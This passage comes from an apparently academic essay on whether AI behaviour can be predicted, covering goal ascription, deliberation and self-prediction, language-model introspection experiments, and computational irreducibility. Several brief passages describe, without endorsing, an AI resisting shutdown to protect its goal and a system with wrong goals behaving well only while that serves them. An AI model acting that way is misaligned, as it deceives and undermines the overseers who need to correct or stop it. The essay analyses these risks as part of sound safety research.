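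Dennett recognises that people can ascribe goals too freely. He jokes that the lectern in his lecture room might believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but Dennett rejects the ascription because it predicts nothing we didn't already know. He also observes that when a prediction about a person fails, we usually revise our view of what they knew or wanted before we doubt that they are rational. If we make such revisions without restraint, we can fit an explanation to any action after it happens, but we can't predict what anyone will do.

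Dennett accepts that the beliefs we attribute to an agent depend on the desires we attribute to it, and vice versa. For living things, he bases these attributions partly on what the creature needs to survive and on the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. An AI system has no comparable needs. The nearest equivalent is what its developers trained it to do, which may differ from what it learned to do.

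*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a check that uses a system's internal states rather than its record of behaviour. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of a task in which an agent can't see everything relevant and has to act on its beliefs about the rest. Given a POMDP and a complete model of how the system's internal states change, one can in principle check whether those states work as beliefs about what the agent can't see, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and the goal. A system can fail this check, but passing means little if the goal is undemanding. If a goal values all outcomes equally, for example, every action is optimal. The necessary model of internal states is also difficult to obtain for a large neural network.

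The objection about learned goals is the strongest of the three. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot trained to find the red square in a labyrinth. Its developers assume it has learned to value finding the square, but it may have learned to prefer red ground. If it gets red paint after its release, it may start painting everything red. Both goals produce the same behaviour in training, so the developers can't tell from its success there which one it learned.

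Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do either. In Bellot and colleagues' medical example, the observer knows that the system's goal is to choose the treatment that works, but not what the system believes about the disease. The passenger on the way to the airport needs to know both that the friend wants to get there and that the friend knows the city.

Developers can test for the wrong goal by giving the robot red paint before they release it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar test of a language model agent, which changed the agent's environment in controlled ways and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent's behaviour was robust when a change left the task equally difficult, and when it had to reach one goal as a step towards another. However, the difficulty of the task and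 irrelevant features that looked like goals did affect its behaviour. Predicting this agent from its assigned goal would therefore work fairly well in some conditions and badly in others.

The researchers also warn that a system with the wrong goals might behave well when doing so serves those goals, so they examined the model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. This sensible precaution gives observers evidence that the dealer can't get from a record of Ruth's refusals. But a test with red paint doesn't cover other cases. A commenter on *Grokking the intentional stance* asks what about the workings of trained systems would let us model them as agents and still be right in situations unlike their training. The 2026 experiments help show where such a model fails for one agent, but they don't answer the general question.

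Another approach predicts results without ascribing goals. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), propose training a second program, an "assessor", on a record of when an AI system succeeded and when it failed. They imagine six self-driving systems that each complete 62.5 per cent of journeys safely on average. One system's failures depend mainly on how winding the road is, and another's on fog. For two of the others, neither factor gives a simple pattern. A passenger can use the first two fairly safely by staying at home in the wrong conditions, but can't do this with the last two. As in Yudkowsky's airport example, nobody has to predict the turns. Zhou and colleagues aim to estimate when a system will succeed, not to verify it fully. Like other behavioural predictors, an assessor can be less reliable when conditions change.

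Some narrow systems have hand-written goals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, say that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to predict its "local, specific game behavior". The programmers still knew that it would try to win, because they had written the procedure it used to choose its moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that AGI is unlikely to come with such a procedure, since developers still train the leading systems instead of writing their goals by hand.

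But they are wrong to grant that knowing a system's hard-wired utility function would solve the prediction problem. Suppose a delivery robot gets 1 point for each parcel it delivers and loses 50 for damaging a parked car. If a car blocks its way to 10 deliveries, pushing past would gain 10 points and lose 50, so the robot waits. If a car blocks its way to 60, pushing past would gain 60 points and lose 50, so the robot pushes past. An observer could know this function exactly and still not know whether the robot will ever damage a car, because that depends on whether a car ever blocks its way to more than 50 deliveries. Knowing a system's goal is enough to predict that it won't cause harm only if the goal rules out harm in every situation the system could face.

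Some predictions don't require knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power was for, because efficient power is useful for many purposes. Similarly, a sufficiently capable system that understood it could be switched off might resist, whatever its goal, because it would be less likely to achieve that goal once it was off. This gives a reason to expect harm, but a developer who wants to show that a system is safe needs a reason to expect that it will stay within the target set.

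Finally, predicting an agent from its goal means assuming that the goal stays the same while the agent thinks. Kasparov might decide during the game that he would rather let his opponent win. Ruth is still deciding how much her employees' jobs matter compared with 300,000 euros and her bad back, so whether their confidence on Monday proves correct depends partly on what she decides by Friday. Knowing the goal may be enough to predict the result if an agent deliberates only about how to reach it, but if the agent also deliberates about what to aim for, the observer first has to predict which goal it will choose.

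## Whether a deliberator can foresee its own conclusion

According to the self-prediction assumption, Ruth can't be certain of her answer to the buyer until she has thought the matter through. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support this by appeal to intuition, but philosophers have argued about a closely related claim since at least the 1950s. Isaac Levi summarized that claim as "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that while I treat an act as open to me, I can't also treat it as something to forecast.

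### Certainty and probability

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions of this idea. According to the weak thesis, someone who is making a choice doesn't give any of the options a probability of 0 or 1. According to the strong thesis, she doesn't give them any probabilities at all. If Ruth says "I'm still deciding, but I'm certain I'll refuse", her statement conflicts with both theses. "I'm still deciding, but there's a 70 per cent chance I'll refuse" conflicts only with the strong thesis.

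Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends both theses but words the weak one more carefully, because a probability of 0 doesn't always mean something is impossible. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the probability that the share of heads never settled at one half would be 0, but this would still be logically possible. Levi therefore requires only that a deliberator regard every option as a serious possibility.

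The self-prediction argument requires only that an agent cannot foresee its own decision with certainty. The strong thesis, that an agent cannot have even a probable forecast of its own decision, still matters because, if it were true, one could try to use the same argument against predictors that give only probabilities.

The two debates also differ about timing. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that Ruth can know the result *before* she starts to deliberate. Levi's theses cover only the choice a person is making now, and he allows people to predict their own later choices just as they predict other people's. He would not object to Ruth predicting Friday's answer on Monday morning if she hadn't begun to deliberate. Rabinowicz reports that Frederic Schick would extend the weak thesis to choices a person expects to face later, and that Wolfgang Spohn, the other main defender of the strong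 thesis, seems to have considered a similar extension. Without such an extension, Levi's view would not support the self-prediction assumption even if it were successfully defended.

### The argument from betting

The best-known arguments for the strong thesis start from a standard way of measuring belief. Suppose a ticket pays 100 euros if it rains on Saturday, and Ruth would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 45 euros. Her betting rate for rain is 45/100, so decision theorists say her probability for rain is 45 per cent. As long as the sums are small, their size shouldn't matter. If she would pay 45 euros for a chance to win 100, she would also pay 9 for a chance to win 20.

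Spohn argued that this method fails when the bet is about the bettor's own choice. Suppose a customer asks Ruth to do a rush job on Saturday, and working is worth 40 euros less to her than staying at home, even with the pay. Someone then offers her a ticket that costs 100 euros and pays 150 if she works. If she buys it and works, she gains 50 euros on the ticket and loses 40 by working, which leaves her 10 euros better off than staying at home without it. A ticket that costs 20 euros and pays 30 has the same odds, but the 10 euros she would gain on it don't make up for the 40. So she should buy the 100-euro ticket and turn down the 20-euro one. She would treat the two tickets alike if they were about rain, because their odds are the same, but here only the size of the gain matters. She therefore has no betting rate for working, and if probabilities are betting rates, she has no probability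 for it either.

Rabinowicz objects that buying the ticket isn't the same as deciding to work. Suppose Ruth thinks there is one chance in five that she would stay in bed on Saturday even after buying the 100-euro ticket. Buying it then gives her four chances in five of gaining 10 euros and one in five of losing 100, an average loss of 12 euros. So the odds matter unless she is certain that she will do whatever pays best. If she is certain of that and can work out what pays best, she is also certain of what she will do, which the weak thesis rules out.

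The argument doesn't need this certainty. Before anyone offers Ruth a ticket, she thinks it unlikely that she will work. The offer gives her a reason to buy the ticket and then work, so she now thinks it likely. A bet can't measure her original probability if the offer changes it. But Rabinowicz points out that this would also apply to a bet on whether she will work on a Saturday next month, and most people think they can assign probabilities to what they will do next month. We could save those probabilities by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, so that it can't influence her. This doesn't help with a present choice, because if she decides about the bet and the job at the same moment, she has no time to forget.

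Rabinowicz therefore accepts that a deliberator has no ordinary betting rate for her present options. He concludes that probabilities do not always match betting rates, and that she may still have a probability for each option. He describes an unusual bet that could measure it. Ruth agrees to a price for a ticket that pays 100 euros if she works, but the other party decides whether she must buy or sell it, and she has no idea which. The agreement gives her no motive to work or to stay at home. If she thinks she is 10 per cent likely to work, the ticket is worth 10 euros to her. At a price of 15 she would lose 5 on average if she had to buy, and at 5 she would lose 5 on average if she had to sell, so a cautious person would agree only to 10. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this uncertain about what the other party will do.

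In Levi's version, the bet and the act are a single decision. Suppose someone offers Ruth a ticket that costs 99 euros and pays 100 if she stays at home. The table shows what each of her four options is worth in euros, compared with staying at home without a ticket.

| | Buys the ticket | Doesn't buy the ticket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at home | +1 | 0 |
| Works | −139 | −40 |

At any price below 100 euros, her best option is to buy the ticket and stay at home. Her betting rate for staying at home is therefore 1, and if betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will stay. According to the weak thesis, working is then no longer an option for her. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so people's only options would be the rational ones, and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. To avoid this result, Levi holds that deliberators should not assign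 probabilities to their options.

Rabinowicz replies that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. Levi answers that Ruth controls both parts, so the example leaves no doubt about whether she will stay at home after buying the ticket. If she considered the bet alone, as a bet on something outside her control, she would no longer be deliberating.

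Levi seems right that the price Ruth would pay depends on what she means to do. As he acknowledges, the price therefore doesn't measure how likely she thinks she is to do it. He also grants that she could have such a probability without contradicting herself, as long as she doesn't use it to work out what her options are worth, but he thinks it would be useless to her. That claim is much weaker than the slogan suggests, and it doesn't rule out a predictor that gives probabilities.

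### Whether the probability of an act is any use

Spohn also has a simpler argument. People choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so there is no point in crediting them with probabilities for their acts. The decision theorist James Joyce accepts that these probabilities play no part in the choice but sees no reason to ban them. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* gives his formula for the expected value of an act *A*:

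Exp(*A*) = Σ P(*S* ‖ *A*) × u(*A*, *S*)

To evaluate an act *A*, one multiplies the value of doing *A* in each state *S* of the world by the probability of *S* if one does *A*, and adds up the results. Suppose the shop is worth 500,000 euros to Ruth if her landlord renews the lease and 150,000 if he doesn't, and she thinks renewal 40 per cent likely. Refusing the offer is worth 0.4 × 500,000 + 0.6 × 150,000 = 290,000 euros. Selling is worth 300,000 whatever the landlord does, so it is better by 10,000 euros, whether Ruth thinks she is 5 or 95 per cent likely to sell. The probability of the act does not enter the calculation, so Joyce thinks it does no harm.

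It doesn't drop out for someone who enjoys defying predictions, as Askell points out, and the predictions can be the person's own. Suppose Ruth likes to surprise herself so much that each act is worth an extra 40,000 euros multiplied by the probability she gave to *not* doing it. If *p* is her probability for selling, then selling is worth 300,000 + 40,000 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 290,000 + 40,000 × *p*. At *p* = 0.9, selling is worth 304,000 and refusing 326,000, so she should refuse. At *p* = 0.1, selling is worth 336,000 and refusing 294,000, so she should sell. The options are equally good only at *p* = 0.625. Ruth can't be certain of what she will do, because certainty would give her a reason to do the opposite, but she can consistently assign selling a probability of 0.625. Her case therefore supports the weak thesis and counts against the strong one, though few people are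 like her.

Rabinowicz thinks that assigning probabilities to one's own acts can be useful to ordinary people too. If someone finds an option unattractive and thinks she is unlikely to choose it, she can save time by giving it little thought. Such probabilities also explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known story, a man has to choose between two cities and believes that Death is waiting in whichever one he will choose. As he inclines towards Damascus, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he starts to prefer the other city, until the same reasoning makes Damascus look better again. He wouldn't go back and forth without some estimate of what he is about to do.

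In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) studies mathematical models of this kind of feedback. His main example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains 1,000 dollars. An opaque box contains a million dollars if a very good predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to take both. Suppose you believe there is a 90 per cent chance that the million is there if you take only the opaque box and a 10 per cent chance if you take both. If you treat your choice as evidence about the prediction, taking only the opaque box is worth 900,000 dollars on average and taking both is worth 101,000.

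In a model by Brian Skyrms that Huttegger discusses, the deliberator begins with a probability for each act and raises the probability of whichever act currently looks better, here taking one box. But the surer she becomes that she will take one box, the less she can learn from the act about the opaque box, because she already expects to choose it. The gap between the 90 and the 10 per cent therefore shrinks. When it reaches a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth only 1,000 dollars, the same amount she would gain by also taking the transparent box. Deliberation then stops, with the deliberator nearly certain that she will take one box. If she starts out sure enough that she will take both, deliberation ends with that choice instead. The agents are idealised, so the models are not evidence about how people think, but they show that an agent can consistently hold and revise probabilities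 for its own acts while it deliberates.

### Gaps in what a deliberator believes

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek attacks the strong thesis and rebuts many of the main arguments for it. He objects that a person's probabilities would have to vanish when she starts to deliberate and reappear when she stops, although she has received no new evidence. The gaps would also spread to other events. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, where his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. He also finds it odd that onlookers may assign a probability to his choice when he may not, since he usually has better evidence about it than they do.

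Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are common. They imagine Miss Marple, who is 75 per cent confident until lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she discovers new evidence, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. During that time it would be misleading to say that she is 75 per cent confident, but she doesn't have a new figure yet. If deliberation is a way of updating one's beliefs about what one will do, it will leave a similar gap while it lasts.

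Liu and Price also think the gap has a deeper reason. If someone asks Ruth whether she believes her landlord will renew the lease, she thinks about the landlord, not about her own mind. Similarly, if someone asks whether she is going to sell, she normally thinks about whether to sell. Liu and Price follow the philosopher Richard Moran in calling this "transparency". In their example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He can answer the second question with a forecast. But if she asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order it *today*, he has only one question to answer, and he answers it by deciding whether to have toast.

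Liu and Price conclude that the dispute is partly about words. If "credence", the philosophers' term for a degree of belief, includes a record of what someone thought before she began to deliberate, then a deliberator can obviously have credences about her options. They also allow a tentative forecast from earlier deliberation, which they think covers Joyce's probabilities. They exclude only a credence that rests on evidence about oneself, as if about another person, while one is still deciding. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, instead describes the thesis as the claim that it isn't rational for deliberators to take evidence about their likely choices into account, which they could avoid doing even if they had the evidence.

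Liu and Price consider a guest whose phone predicts his order while he makes up his mind. They don't object to this, because the phone doesn't share responsibility for his decision and so, they say, isn't part of the agent in the relevant sense. Ruth is in the same position if she has the buyer's program. On their account, she could have an accurate forecast, but she couldn't let it answer the question for her while she was still deciding. So even this version of the thesis, which Liu and Price call categorical, doesn't rule out such a program.

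### A deliberator who knows everything

In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Derek Baker argues that an omniscient being could never rationally deliberate about what to do. Such a being would know every future event, including its own acts, so it would have nothing left to decide. Baker uses this to challenge a theory of reasons, which he attributes to Michael Smith and others, on which you ought to do whatever a perfectly rational and omniscient version of you would do or advise. If that version of you couldn't deliberate, its choices can't explain what you ought to do.

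Baker's argument depends on the premise that a rational agent can't deliberate about an act if she already knows that she will do it. He narrows this premise in two ways. First, he limits it to knowledge from sources other than the agent's own deliberation, such as a brain scan, an oracle or past experience. This excludes Ruth's knowledge that she will refuse once she has decided to. Second, he requires certainty rather than ordinary knowledge. A writer may know from experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline, yet it still makes sense for him to consider whether to finish it, because this time might be different. Baker's final claim is that an agent who is certain of her act on grounds other than her own deliberation can't rationally deliberate about it.

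David Hunt objects that arguments of this kind confuse "I will do it" with "I can't avoid doing it". Ruth may be certain that she will refuse to sell and still believe that she could sell. The objection leads Baker to doubt the intuition that deliberation would be pointless. He argues separately that a perfectly rational omniscient agent would have to reason like a fatalist. This argument relies on assumptions about how a rational agent's intentions must fit its beliefs.

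Baker's final claim is very close to the self-prediction assumption, because it concerns certainty that doesn't come from deliberating. Like the weak thesis, however, it rules out only the combination of certainty and deliberation. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need to show that an intelligent agent can't obtain the certainty. Suppose Ruth runs the buyer's program on Monday, and it correctly predicts that she will refuse. Baker's claim implies that she has no reason to go on deliberating, but not that the program was impossible. Baker's omniscient being is certain about everything and never deliberates.

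Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that the program is supposed to predict the result of Ruth's deliberation, and if she doesn't deliberate, there is no result. That would be a problem for a program whose prediction depends on her deliberating after she has seen it. But she could deliberate as usual without using the program, and its prediction could still come true. Even if she can't both use the program and deliberate, that doesn't show which of the two she must give up.

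The weak thesis may even help a developer who wants a safe system. If an agent is certain that it won't leave the target set, then on Levi's view leaving isn't one of its options, and it deliberates only about what to do inside the set. Similarly, an honest shopkeeper doesn't usually consider robbing her customers. Nothing in the debate establishes that every sufficiently intelligent agent must treat leaving the set as an option.

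### Experiments on language models

The philosophers disagree about what a deliberator can rationally believe, but experiments can measure how well a system predicts itself. Language models are convenient subjects because a researcher can ask a model how it would answer a question, then ask it that question in a separate conversation. Researchers have mostly wanted to know whether a model has "privileged access", meaning information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks.

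Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether they would continue a series with an even number or what the second letter of their reply would be. The models had to respond without writing out any reasoning. Without further training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, so the researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a different model on the same examples and tested both on new kinds of task.

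Each model predicted its own answers better than another model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own answers 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6 per cent of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour made little difference after the first 10,000. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage in predicting its own answers was less than one percentage point.

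The trained models could also estimate probabilities for their own answers. If a model asked to name an animal outputs "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict a 70 per cent chance that the second letter will be "a". On a task like this, training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while an outside model given the same training had an error of 21.3. In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

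Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may do this by "self-simulation", internally computing the answer it would give and then reading off the feature in question. If so, the model still has to work out its answer in order to predict it. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They did no better than guessing the most common result when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. Self-knowledge also didn't help predict whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent.

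*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) later objected to this comparison because two models may differ in their training data or in how they learn, so one may predict itself better without looking inward. A fairer outsider would be a model with nearly the same internal knowledge. Using this stricter comparison on grammar and word prediction, the researchers found that a model's stated judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar finding, that models are good at predicting whatever resembles them and that each model resembles itself most. On that view, Llama's advantage comes from similarity, like the advantage Ruth's twin sister would have in predicting Ruth.

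An outsider can sometimes judge a model's state well from its text alone. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which a model writes a sentence and then judges its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. A wild sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader, so the researchers also gave the prompt and the sentence to other models. The first model's judgement would indicate privileged access only if it was better than theirs.

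The results from 2026 are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation of its answer helps someone predict its behaviour. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more informative in every family tested, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. This is evidence of some privileged self-knowledge, but the model explains its answer after giving it, so the experiment doesn't test foresight.

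Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no evidence that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. They collected surprising behaviour from ordinary conversations and tested what caused it by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. They then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Training improved the predictions considerably, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Both models are small and were run without step-by-step reasoning, so results might differ for larger models that reason at length.

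Even a correct self-report may not come from observing one's own thinking. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to choose according to random preference weights and then asked them to report the weights. Other models couldn't guess the weights, so the reports contained information not available to outsiders. But training may also have stored the weights as a fact about the model, which it could recall as people recall their blood group. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from the 1970s in which people, too, were confident but wrong about what had caused their choices. It calls the evidence on privileged access in language models mixed.

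The self-prediction assumption rules out only certainty about one's own conclusion, so it matters little whether a model predicts its own answers better than an outsider does. GPT-4o's average score of 49.4 per cent on questions about its own answers is consistent with the assumption. Low scores give it little support, though, because they may reflect the weaknesses of particular models. A clear counterexample would be a system that always knew at once what it would conclude after long reasoning, but in Binder and colleagues' experiments self-prediction failed once the answers became long.

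## Whether a conclusion can be known without going through the reasoning

If a language model predicts its answer by silently computing it, as Binder and colleagues suggest, it still does all the reasoning, just earlier. Skipping the reasoning would require a way to compute an agent's conclusion in fewer steps than the agent's own reasoning takes. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have only an intuition that no such shortcut exists. But computer scientists have proved some related theorems, and neuroscientists and AI researchers have tried to detect decisions before the agent has finished making them.

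A shorter method can sometimes reach the same conclusion as a long piece of reasoning. Adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions, but someone who knows that the total is half of 100 × 101 gets 5,050 almost at once. Ruth's four days of deliberation are therefore not evidence that her conclusion requires that many steps. She may go over the lease five times and come to the same view each time, in which case a predictor could go over it just once.

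A faster computer isn't a shortcut, because it still goes through all the reasoning. If the buyer had a perfect copy of Ruth's mind that ran a thousand times as fast, it would get through her four days of thinking in about six minutes. Work done beforehand is harder to classify. Ruth's oldest friend may need only a second to guess her answer, but the friend has spent years getting to know her. The theorems concern only the steps a predictor takes after it receives the question, so they don't rule out a predictor that has already stored the answers to a limited list of questions.

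### Agents that no faster predictor gets right

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems if they have more time, a result called the time hierarchy theorem. The proof is a diagonal argument with a time limit. To apply it to prediction, suppose a program called Quick takes a description of any agent and a yes-or-no question, and always predicts the agent's answer within 1,000 steps.

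1. Write an agent called Opposite, which contains a copy of Quick and a description of itself.
2. When somebody asks Opposite a question, it runs Quick on its own description and that question. This takes at most 1,000 steps.
3. Opposite then gives the answer that Quick did not predict, which takes another 10 steps.
4. Opposite therefore always answers within 1,010 steps, and Quick is always wrong about it.

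A slower predictor can be right about Opposite, since it only has to run Opposite for 1,010 steps and report the answer. But another agent could run that slower predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. So no predictor that always finishes sooner than the agents it predicts is right about all of them. Unlike the halting problem, this result concerns agents that always answer by a deadline. Anyone can find out what such an agent will do by running it, but this may take as many steps as the agent itself takes.

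The theorem itself is stronger, because its proof constructs a single agent that defeats every sufficiently fast predictor. This agent receives the text of a program as its question. It runs the program on the program's own text, within a budget of steps that grows with the length of the text, and gives the opposite answer. Any program that finishes within the budget therefore disagrees with the agent on at least one question, so it can't predict the agent correctly. Simulating another program takes extra work, which makes the agent slower than the programs it defeats, so the theorem doesn't rule out a predictor that is only slightly faster than the agent.

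Seth Lloyd of MIT applied the theorem to decisions in *A Turing test for free will* (2013). He uses the term "decider" for anything that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision, including a thermostat, a phone's operating system and a dog choosing whether to fight or flee. If a decider hasn't answered by its deadline, he counts the answer as no. He concludes that any general method for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the decider does, even when a decider is predicting itself. He thinks this is why people feel free even if physics determines what they do.

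Lloyd also claims that predicting our decisions takes, on average, at least as much computing as we do to reach them. The proof doesn't support "on average", because it shows only that every general method is sometimes too slow, and a method might be too slow only for agents built to defeat it. Ruth doesn't decide by running the buyer's program and doing the opposite of what it predicts, and the proof gives no reason to think that her kind of deliberation is equally hard to predict.

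One of Lloyd's own stories is a counterexample to the broader claim. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. She didn't need to follow his thoughts about the menu, because they always led to the same dish. Lloyd tells the story to show that a choice can be a mystery to the person making it but not to others. However, he could have made the same prediction from the same record of lunches. His test for whether something will believe it has free will includes the question "Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?", and he says that a decider able to simulate itself is lying if it answers yes. But it seems that a man who always orders the same lunch can truthfully say he can predict some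 of his decisions.

### Processes that nobody can skip through

Stephen Wolfram's 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out its result is to go through essentially every step. He applies the term to ordinary processes, not only contrary ones. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) contrasts such processes with the orbit of a gas planet, which astronomers can predict from Kepler's laws without considering any of the planet's enormous number of molecules.

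Wolfram's examples include rows of black and white cells, in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Suppose the row starts with one black cell. If a cell becomes black whenever it or either neighbour is black, the black stretch grows by one cell on each side at every step, so we can tell without working through the steps that it will be 2,000,001 cells long after a million of them. Under another rule, which Wolfram calls rule 30, each cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. The middle of the resulting pattern looks random, and Wolfram conjectures that there is no quick way to calculate it. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether one can find the colour of the middle cell after *n* steps with less than about *n* steps of work.

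Wolfram suggests that human behaviour is irreducible in this way and that this makes our will seem free. According to Krumm and Müller, he didn't define the idea exactly. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later called a function *f* irreducible if every efficient program for computing *f*(*n*) essentially has to compute *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(*n* − 1). If *f*(*n*) were Ruth's state of mind after *n* steps of thought, nobody could efficiently work out Friday's state without working out Tuesday's. But Krumm and Müller note that it isn't clear how many functions meet this definition, and nobody has shown that human deliberation does. Lloyd's proof is about artificial agents, and Wolfram has no proof of his claim about natural processes.

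Whether a predictor has a shortcut can also depend on what it knows. Suppose someone starts with 2 and repeatedly squares the number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on. Anyone who notices the cycle can work out the thousandth result without calculating all the earlier ones. If the divisor is instead the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, the cycle is normally far too long to find by repeated squaring. Cryptographers know of no practical way for someone with an ordinary computer who doesn't know the primes to skip the steps. Someone who does know them can find the trillionth result with a few thousand multiplications. If an agent based a decision on that result, the decision would be irreducible for nearly everyone, including the agent, but easy to predict for whoever chose the primes. Similarly,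 a developer could know something about how a system works that provides a shortcut the system lacks.

### The cook and the computer in the safe

Krumm and Müller think that what matters in predicting a choice is whether the simulation had to contain something that corresponds to the person's thoughts, not how fast it ran. They imagine John, an emotional cook who chooses among thousands of breakfasts. One morning, thoughts of his late Canadian wife lead him to make an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, researchers scanned his flat and his brain, locked the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and started a simulation. If it finishes before breakfast, they can tell John that they knew what he would cook. If it finishes later, they can open the safe in front of him and show that the computer reached the same result from the previous night's data. Krumm and Müller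 argue that the delay has no bearing on whether the choice was John's own.

They call a process the "computational source" of its behaviour if any attempt to reproduce the behaviour, however long it takes, typically has to include a nearly exact copy of the relevant steps. This idea is closer to what Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need than irreducibility is. If Ruth's deliberation is the computational source of her decision, no program, fast or slow, can output "refuse" without going through a nearly exact copy of her reasoning about the lease, her back and her employees. When she runs the buyer's program, she therefore learns her conclusion through her own reasoning, carried out on a different machine.

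Krumm and Müller conjecture that every universal machine, meaning one that can run any program, has to reproduce most programs by going through them step by step. They allow exceptions for programs with obvious inefficiencies. The universal machines in textbooks do work step by step. Proving the conjecture for all universal machines requires a test for whether one machine's run contains a copy of another's, and Krumm and Müller found faults in each test they tried.

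They first required that a simple function be able to read the program's successive states from the states of the machine. But they describe a machine that goes through a program step by step while encrypting nearly all the data it isn't using at that moment. It fails the test even though it copies the program, because no simple function can read the copy. They also describe a "clock" machine, which only keeps the input and counts steps. It passes the test even though it copies nothing, because a formally simple function could take the input and the count and carry out the simulation itself. Their last proposal is that similar states of the program should correspond to similar states of the machine, but they could not say precisely what "similar" means. In the published version, *Free Agency and Determinism* (2023), they still say that they have not answered the question completely.

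Proving the conjecture would not rule out the buyer's program, because a universal machine has to reproduce every program, while the buyer's program has to predict only Ruth. The conjecture also covers only most programs. Krumm and Müller say that many universal machines, but perhaps not all, might have to copy a particular agent such as John.

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) goes much further, claiming that autonomy implies undecidability. If so, no agent with a firm deadline is autonomous, because one can find out what it will do by simulating it until the deadline. Ruth has to answer by noon on Friday, and it would be odd to conclude that this alone deprives her of autonomy. The paper also claims that AI systems can only imitate agency, so its theorem would not help show that they are unpredictable.

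### Features that are cheaper than the answer

All these results concern an agent's exact output. A coarse feature of that output may be much easier to compute. For example, the last digit of 7,483 × 2,916 depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Since 3 × 6 = 18, the product ends in 8. Finding the whole product, 21,820,428, by long multiplication takes 16 single-digit multiplications, plus additions. If the factors had a thousand digits each, the whole product would take a million single-digit multiplications, but the last digit would still take only one.

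Rule 30 also has a feature that is easy to predict. Starting from one black cell, its pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step. After a million steps it is therefore 2,000,001 cells wide, with a black cell at each end, even if there is no quick way to find out the colours in between. Similarly, we can easily predict that the lorry-loading program's load will stay within the weight limit.

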